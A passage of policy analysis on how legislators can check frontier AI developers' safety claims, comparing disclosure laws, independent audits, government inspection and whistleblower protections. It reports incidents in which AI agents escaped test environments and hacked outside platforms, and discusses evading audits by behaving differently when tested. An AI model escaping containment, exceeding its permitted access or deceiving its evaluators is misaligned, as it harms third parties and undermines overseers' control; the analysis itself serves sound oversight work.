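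Unravelling can also fail when claims are checkable, if readers do not treat silence as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in an experiment published in 2021, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, which earned them more because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after each round. A legislative aide seldom learns what a company left out, and so has little chance to become more sceptical in the same way.

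Suppose half the readers in the ten-developer example always assume that a silent developer is average, at 5.5, while the other half reason correctly. Developers 4 to 10 still publish, but 1, 2 and 3, the developers an overseer most needs to hear from, now stay silent because that gives them an average assumed rating of 3.75, above their actual ratings.

SB 53 penalises a company for a missing report, but the company can still leave out an embarrassing test if the omission does not make the report misleading. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, debated whether penalties for false statements push companies to say less about catastrophic risk. One replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that the penalty does more good than harm if the law compels enough detail. That condition is hard to meet under California's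 wording, which requires companies to say only how they "approach" each topic.

### What a false statement costs

By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, a penalty makes a statement more credible only if the expected fine exceeds what the speaker would gain by lying. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that lies is less likely to be fined than to be discovered, because the attorney general must also decide to sue and then win against a company that says it acted in good faith. If the chances of discovery, of a lawsuit after discovery, and of a win after a lawsuit were each 50%, the company would pay in one case out of eight, and the expected fine would be at most $125,000.

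In this example, a company is at the $500 million revenue threshold, and an honest report would force it to delay a model at a cost of $20 million, or about two weeks' revenue. The table shows how much the company would have to lose beyond the fine, such as from lawsuits or departing customers, before a false report was no longer worthwhile. It assumes that the company always receives the maximum fine if the false report is exposed.

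| Chance of exposure | Expected fine | Other losses needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,999 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $199 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $39 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $19 million |

Even if a company were certain to be caught, the fine would not be enough to deter it from making a false statement to avoid the delay. The original $10 million cap would not have been enough either. A court could count several violations, but it would have to impose the maximum fine more than 20 times to exceed the cost of the delay. The fine matters even less to larger companies. One with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. But the fine may well deter a false statement that saves a company only a few thousand dollars of paperwork.

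### Reputation, lawsuits and the chance of being caught

Supporters reply that a company could have to pay more than the fine. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a clause that preserves every duty and remedy under other laws, so people harmed by a model could still sue. They could cite the company's published framework as evidence of the precautions it knew about. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as the example of how much companies can end up paying. The four biggest US cigarette companies settled with state and territorial attorneys general in 1998, on terms that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

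Lawsuits on that scale would make concealing a weakness much more costly. If the weakness had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and courts would hold the company liable for all of it, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. That is a thousand times the expected fine at a 10% chance of exposure. The deterrent is weaker for a company that could not pay the full amount. A company with only $1 billion to lose would face an expected cost of $10 million a year, and everyone else would bear the rest of the risk. Lawsuits can also be slow. Tobacco manufacturers were already funding public statements of doubt in 1954, 44 years before the settlement.

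Damage to reputation can come sooner if someone exposes the lie, and employees could have the largest effect on whether that happens. Suppose each person who knows that a statement is false has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If 30 know, it is about 45%. A company that falsely claimed to have run a large testing programme would need many people to keep quiet. A misleading judgement about what the results mean might involve only a few people, and they could sincerely disagree about whether it was false.

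### How long the start should last

Supporters regard SB 53 as a starting point. Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" and want California to settle basic questions early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also say the state needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing more capable AI.

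The value of a first step like this depends on how much lawmakers learn from it, and the legislature reduced that when it amended the bill. The amendments made companies' assessments of internal-use risks confidential, whereas earlier drafts would have made them public. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that this higher bar for incidents might make it harder for the government to address future harms.

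California is already preparing to go further. On 18 November 2026, less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, the governor's office announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power revives an idea that had drawn criticism in SB 1047. The office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Supporters of SB 53 could present the proposals as the second stage they had always intended, but the recommendations came before the Office of Emergency Services was due to produce its first annual summary of incident notices.

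## The view that independent auditors must check

Even a detailed transparency report is the developer's own account. Supporters of independent audits want an outside expert to check the report against the developer's records and sign an opinion on it. A committee aide could then read that opinion without examining the records, as an investor does with an auditor's opinion on a company's financial statements.

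Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has made the fullest case for independent auditing. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot justify trust. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon, and outsiders often need an expert to interpret the rest. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality can examine the secret material and publish a conclusion about it.

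Representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which he said governments made trustworthy through safeguards rather than banning them or leaving them alone, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. New York had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

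Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests applies here too. The AVERI paper has several authors who work at organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, and a legal duty to hire auditors could bring such organisations more work.

### What an auditor sees at each level

The word "audit" could describe three weeks of outside testing or several years of access to a company's internal messages. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

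| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; an overview of safeguards; written statements and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
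| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; safety-related messages; any decision or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
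| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware; sites, through unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. One of the paper's sample conclusions at this level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hurried aide could easily read that as proof that the system can't. At level 2, the sample conclusion is that auditors repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

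Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can therefore expose mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive its auditor might succeed. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this in a Lawfare interview as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

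The paper also recommends that auditors examine whole companies, because an accurate opinion about one model can mislead. A company might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or it might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without the safeguards.

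### The Illinois audit clause

Under the act the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", but this rule would presumably bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer. It does not clearly stop an audit firm from selling the developer other services or earning most of its income from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would restrict both, and would require a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms. They acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

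The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, expects developers to consider the four largest accounting firms, as WIRED reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Wisor also named smaller research organisations, including AVERI itself.

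The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor then examines compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and the ban on false or misleading statements. If the developer's published test results materially differ from its logs, the auditor should report the difference. Incident notices fall under Section 15, so the auditor need not check whether the state received every required notice.

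The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess in detail the internal controls meant to keep the developer to its rules. The report must also disclose conflicts of interest, the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The description of methods may be the most useful part for a lay reader, because it shows whether the auditor checked the developer's summaries against the logs or only read the summaries.

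Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply, so by default they see no more than the public does. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could seek it later.

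The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days start at delivery, which outsiders cannot observe, so an aide who finds no audit report on a company's website in December 2028 will not know whether it is late. The aide could ask the company when it hired the auditor and when it expects the report.

An adverse finding has no automatic consequence, so the developer does not have to withdraw a model or follow the auditor's recommendations. But breaking its own framework is itself a violation, and the Illinois General Assembly set the same maximum penalties for it as for having no audit. An adverse report would therefore give the attorney general, who would decide whether to sue, a signed expert account of a possible violation. A favourable report gives the company no immunity, though its lawyers would surely cite it as evidence of good faith.

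### Whether the company followed its plan, and whether the plan is good enough

Suppose a developer's framework requires three tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons and a committee review before each release. A compliance audit is a records check, in which the auditor looks for the test logs and the minutes of the committee's meeting. An aide could not carry it out alone. A safety audit requires a technical check of whether three tests are enough to reveal the danger and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

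Illinois requires a compliance audit. Wisor, who helped shape the bill, told WTTW that a company could do everything in its framework, and have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor called the law a huge step forward and wants the next step to be outside evaluation of the risks themselves.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the narrower audit as a modest requirement while experts still dispute how to measure safety. It also points out that some developers' frameworks contain sentences an auditor cannot test, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Under the loose Illinois wording, an auditor could truthfully report compliance with a plan that commits the company to very little. A conscientious auditor would have some room to point this out in the required assessment of internal controls.

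A compliance audit also needs more than level 1 access, because an auditor at that level cannot find differences between paperwork and practice. Finding those differences is the main purpose of the Illinois clause, and it would require roughly level 2 access. The act does not name a level, but an auditor could argue that test logs and staff interviews are "reasonably necessary".

### Missing standards and missing auditors

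The trade association NetChoice criticised the audit clause in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), arguing that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for such audits. It predicted that they would become "theater". After the bill passed, NetChoice used its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) to ask the governor to veto the bill or strike the clause.

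Some of the testimony no longer applies because it criticised a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" that is not in the final act. NetChoice also exaggerated in saying the bill had no standards for what audits should assess. The auditor assesses compliance with Section 10 and, through it, with the company's own framework.

But the act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and frontier AI has no settled standards. There are no agreed rules for how many test logs to sample, how serious a deviation must be to count as material, or when an auditor with too little access should refuse to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. Another trade group, TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is fair when auditors must decide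 whether a company "substantially complied" with a vague promise, but it doesn't apply when they are checking a fact such as whether a committee met.

There is also a shortage of auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". The NYU Stern centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditing expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams that combine accounting firms, security testers and specialist laboratories, with extra training for academic researchers.

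Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, a few good audit teams might be enough, but the small market also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and charged each the same amount, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and want alternatives to payment by the audited company.

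### Cost and secrecy

The audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although NetChoice warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on startups. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The fine is a weak incentive because a company that skipped its first audit would save about as much as the maximum penalty of $1 million. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations.

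Secrecy is a harder problem, because an auditor who can examine model weights or security plans could leak them, and a firm with several clients might carry one developer's ideas to another. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers, often in closed rooms or through a small team that takes no part in commercial decisions. They also describe software that lets evaluators test a model while protecting both sides' secrets. OpenMined, its developer, had tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

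Illinois lets developers make auditors work on the premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they could prevent anyone from checking the audit afterwards. The Illinois act requires the developer to keep the auditor's report but does not require the auditor to keep the evidence behind it, whereas US auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years.

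### The parallel with financial auditing

Supporters often present the auditing of company accounts as the model. AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms", according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The history of financial auditing gives some support to the view that a legislature can require audits before standards are complete. In 1933, Congress required companies selling securities to the public to have their accounts certified by independent accountants, but the profession didn't adopt its first formal set of generally accepted auditing standards until 1948.

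Some of the lessons in between came from investors' losses. In 1938, about $19 million of the assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out not to exist. Its auditors had not inspected its warehouse inventory because normal practice did not require it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to set standards for the auditors of public companies, inspect their work and punish failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, but Illinois has not created one. AI auditing also lacks the established, state-licensed profession that Congress could rely on in 1933.

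A reader will also learn less from an Illinois audit than from an audited balance sheet. Accounting rules make companies measure profit and debt in broadly the same way, so investors can compare companies once an auditor has vouched for the figures. But each AI developer writes its own framework, so two companies could both receive favourable opinions even if one had promised far more testing than the other. An aide would have to read both frameworks to find out which one had.

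## The view that government must test and inspect for itself

An Illinois auditor is paid by the company it examines and checks that company against a plan the company wrote. Supporters of public inspection want government employees to examine companies against standards the government sets. The most detailed case for this is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

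ARI wants examiners to check whether each developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets a federal minimum. Private firms could eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never delegate the second, because its results shape the next round of rules.

Government testers would run the models against the thresholds in each framework, while a standing team, like the one the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks, would examine the company's practices. The testers could find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and the standing team could find from the files that the company never ran a test. Together, they would carry out both the records checks and the technical checks that a committee aide cannot.

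### What the state can do that others cannot

Only government can force a company to open its files. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that outsiders still needed answered, including how hard the environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. The brief incident report that state laws require would answer few of these questions. Officials often cannot tell which details they need until something has gone wrong, so Arnold and Llerena want them to have investigative powers.

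Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, but their requests had no legal force. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that they made these demands "to little avail".

A public inspector also has no client to please. A legislature can summon its own officials, put them under oath and hold them to their answers. On 10 August, a California committee questioned Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services about the hack, and Snow replied that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. But the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was still unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Questioning Snow's office could not establish this, because under SB 53 it receives notices but has no power to inspect.

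Inspection changes the value of a lie too, especially if inspectors can block a release. Take the earlier company that could avoid a $20 million delay by filing a false report. SB 53's fine alone would not deter it, but if inspectors who discover the lie can also impose the delay, the company loses the $20 million as well as the fine. With *v* as the chance of discovery, *C* as the cost of the delay and *F* as the fine, lying pays only while

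v < C / (C + F)

With a $1 million fine and a power to block, inspectors would need to catch about 95% of such lies to deter them. Raising the fine to $20 million would lower that share to half. Without the power to block, a $20 million fine would deter the lies only if inspectors were certain to catch them.

### Who wants public inspectors

The backers of the SAFE AI Act come closest to ARI's position, because their draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican backer, praised it for bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

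Senator Adam Schiff holds only part of this view. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Under his MONITOR Act, the government would decide whether a developer may release a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that private verification organisations would do the testing.

Representative Ro Khanna blames the OpenAI incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, and wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate it. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

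The idea predates the summer's incidents. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed a federal testing programme, and one of its stated purposes was to give Congress its own empirical data.

Developers disagree about how much power a tester should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic has proposed a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment.

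### How the existing bodies work

Three public bodies already test frontier models or have the power to. The British and European staff figures below are from 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | $15 million a year | More than 125 staff for all its work; funded from the EU budget |
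| Access to models | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | By agreement or legal order |
| What it may demand | Nothing | Nothing | Documents, answers and access to a model |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | Fines |
| What it publishes | Research and accounts of selected tests | Technical guidance and evaluations of selected models | A list of models with systemic risk; most filings stay confidential |

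The British government set up its institute in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator, and said from the start that it would not certify any system as safe. Lawmakers can therefore learn from its reports what testers found with the time and access they had, but the institute does not decide whether a model should be on sale.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. The CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* reports that CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, or $3 million for each of the five companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one high-level audit costs several million dollars a year, so CAISI could barely afford to audit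 all five at that level even if it did nothing else.

The European AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can send a company a formal request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can have its own staff or outside experts evaluate the model, and can demand access to the source code. The Commission can then order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

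### Europe's first test, and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their agents broke into outside systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A tester that needed the companies' consent would have had only the documents they volunteered.

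On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. This may matter particularly for OpenAI, because Reuters had linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

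The companies may have a strong legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

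The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data outside a laboratory, and neither company planned these break-ins. The exemption also stops applying once a model is on the market. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, so the Commission may have to establish whether each model was on the market at the time.

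If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can inspect the models that companies sell but has much less power over stronger ones still in testing. ARI would avoid this problem in a US law by defining deployment to include a company's internal use of a model.

### Pay, speed and access

Skilled testers are expensive. The main US civil-service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. If each specialist cost the government $300,000 in salary and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, which would pay for about 330 specialists at that cost. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Neither remedy would match what the companies offer, but inspectors need to outnumber only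 the staff of a few safety teams, and some specialists will accept lower pay for public work.

Government can also be slow. Sexton notes that developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. A standing team would help, because its members would already know the company when a new model arrived. ARI expects that government can maintain deep expertise but may not keep up with the work as developers and risks multiply. ARI would then bring in accredited private verifiers, with government still doing a share of the examinations in every field.

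A company can end a voluntary testing agreement whenever it likes. An institute that publishes a harsh report might get less time with the next model, and its staff know this. Legal powers remove that threat, but inspectors still depend partly on the developer, because they can demand only what they know or suspect exists and will usually need company engineers to explain the systems. Whistleblowers can help, and under ARI's plan, an employee's disclosure could trigger an extra examination.

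### Who controls the testers

The June order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model illustrates the risk of political control. Sexton writes that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety testing. The government issued no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, and it did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. An outsider cannot tell from this whether officials acted because of evidence or because of their poor relations with Anthropic.

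Establishing the testing body in law would not by itself make it independent. Under one draft bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The three main bills now before Congress would give the Commerce Department the power to block models, so testers could come under pressure from the department that acts on their findings.

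ARI responds by proposing limits on the emergency power. Only senior officials named in the statute could use it, and an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. This would help a lay overseer, because the government would have to set out its reasons before a judge. But the safeguard works only against unjustified orders. If a minister wanted to protect a favoured company, officials could issue no order, and no court would review that decision.

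### Federal or state inspectors

Khanna opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and does not regret doing so. He told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". There are practical reasons to agree. Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the resources, expertise and legitimacy to deal with national security. Federal testers can more easily use classified information, and if several states ran their own inspections, they would compete for the same few specialists to examine the same few companies.

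Relying on Congress is slow. More than two years after the veto of SB 1047, no federal inspection law exists. Federal inspectors would also answer to Congress, and a state committee generally cannot compel a federal official to testify. If federal law displaced the state rules, California's legislators could lose their own sources of information and get only what the federal government chose to publish.

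This is why the dispute is often about whether a federal law would override state ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would do so. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it a floor that states may build on. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for the same arrangement, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would leave states their full authority until a strong federal system is in operation.

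### Swapping one expert for another

A legislator who cannot check a developer's claim that a model is safe cannot check the same claim from a government tester. The tester's interests differ from the developer's, which matters to some degree on Goldman's account, but they can still bias its claims. An agency that has cleared a model has a reason to defend its decision, and an inspector may hope for a job at the developer.

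The legislature has more control over an agency than over a company. It sets the agency's budget, can send investigators into its files, and can arrange for a second opinion. In the middle phase of ARI's plan, a government team and a private verifier would both examine each area of risk. If they disagreed, a legislator who understood neither test could still see that something needed explaining. But ARI would let the government settle such disagreements, so in that phase the government would be judging its own work. To benefit from the second opinion, the legislature would need to require the agency to report every disagreement to it, including those the agency considered settled.

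Foreign testers could provide another comparison. Arnold and Llerena describe the UK institute as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers, and note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements. Matching British and American findings would carry weight only if each government had run its own tests.

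## The view that company filings are the wrong tool

Auditors and government inspectors would both begin with the documents a company files, which some critics think is the wrong place to start. One group thinks mandatory disclosure is a poor way to regulate almost anything, and that separate state disclosure rules cost more than the information they produce is worth. The other wants evidence from people and records the company does not control, through whistleblowers, subpoenas and lawsuits.

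### Why compulsory disclosure often fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They looked at mortgage papers, medical consent forms, online contracts and many other disclosures required by US law, and concluded that the method seldom works. Lawmakers must choose the right information, the company must present it fully and clearly, and the reader must notice, understand and use it. Each task is hard. If each had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, disclosure would work about a third of the time.

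A single filing can be too long to absorb, and even short ones add up. If five developers each released four models a year, with a 150-page report for each model, an aide who reads 30 pages an hour would need 100 hours to read every report once. Shortening the reports would help, but developers might cut the details that matter.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain that legislatures keep choosing disclosure because it costs the state little, provokes few opponents and looks like action. They worry that it replaces stronger rules. SB 53 partly fits this account, since California turned to disclosure after a stricter bill failed. But the governor's office proposed compulsory testing within a year of the law taking effect, so disclosure has not obviously stopped the state from going further.

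The criticism of company filings is strongest where an ordinary person, such as a patient or borrower, reads a form alone and must then make an unfamiliar decision. A safety framework has other readers, including rivals, journalists and prosecutors, and any of them can alert the rest. A published statement can also become evidence years later, even if nobody read it at the time.

Pollution reporting is a closer parallel than mortgage forms. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the reported total fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared the factories' figures with readings from government air monitors. Some of the large drops that factories reported did not appear in the monitor readings. For lead and nitric acid, the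 first digits of the reported figures also didn't fit the pattern that genuine measurements usually follow, in which about 30% of numbers begin with a 1.

Supporters of disclosure can point to the fall in reported pollution, and sceptics can point to the mismatch between those reports and the government's own measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton could find the mismatch only because those measurements existed. No comparable network of monitors records what happens inside AI companies.

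### The case against separate state rules

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 different regimes, which burdens startups most. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those that compel disclosures in possible breach of the First Amendment. But he also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The administration therefore objected more clearly to states requiring disclosure than to disclosure itself.

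The patchwork argument is fairly weak against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are closely similar and place most of their duties only on large developers. One framework could satisfy all three, though the detail New York requires would take some extra work. The argument would be much stronger if other states each wrote their own definitions, deadlines and audit rules.

Nobody has the figures to show whether the filings are worth their cost. If a developer spends $5 million a year on them, and the catastrophe they might help prevent would cause $1 billion in damage, they would pay for themselves by lowering the annual chance of that catastrophe by half a percentage point. The first state to require a framework might achieve that. A second state that requires the same framework adds almost nothing to what the public knows, so the sceptics' point applies better to the later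 laws than to the first. The case for New York's and Illinois's laws depends on what they add, such as the register of companies and the audit.

Companies also object that disclosure can reveal their secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 largely avoids that complaint by allowing redactions, but these leave legislative aides with less to check.

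### Who is protected when they speak up

The second camp accepts that outsiders need information but doubts that companies will volunteer it. An employee who attended a meeting can tell an investigator that nobody there discussed the test results, a fact that no framework or transparency report would reveal.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's clause narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But "illusion" is too strong a word, because all three states also have general whistleblower laws, which are broader in some respects.

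| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk | Attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any role | A suspected breach of any law | Government agencies; superiors; public bodies holding an inquiry |
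| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | A suspected breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Superiors; public bodies, including legislators and their staff |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees, defined broadly enough to include some contractors | Same as New York | Government agencies; superiors; public bodies holding an inquiry |

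Illinois's SB 315 adds protections of its own from 2027.

Suppose a software engineer who maintains the billing system at a Californian developer notices that an unreleased model is using outside accounts. If the engineer believes the company has broken a law, section 1102.5 applies. If the engineer sees a danger but no breach of the law, protection may depend on whether the job counts as "addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and a cautious person might stay silent rather than test that in court. A contractor doing the same work would have less protection in California. In New York, section 740 would cover both of them, but it usually requires workers to try to raise the matter with their employer first, which gives the company a warning.

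New York's law is also the most useful to an overseer without technical expertise, because its definition of a public body includes any employee of a state legislature. An AI worker in New York can take a concern straight to a committee aide. In California, a worker would be more clearly protected if the committee opened an inquiry first, so a committee that wants to hear from insiders has a reason to open one.

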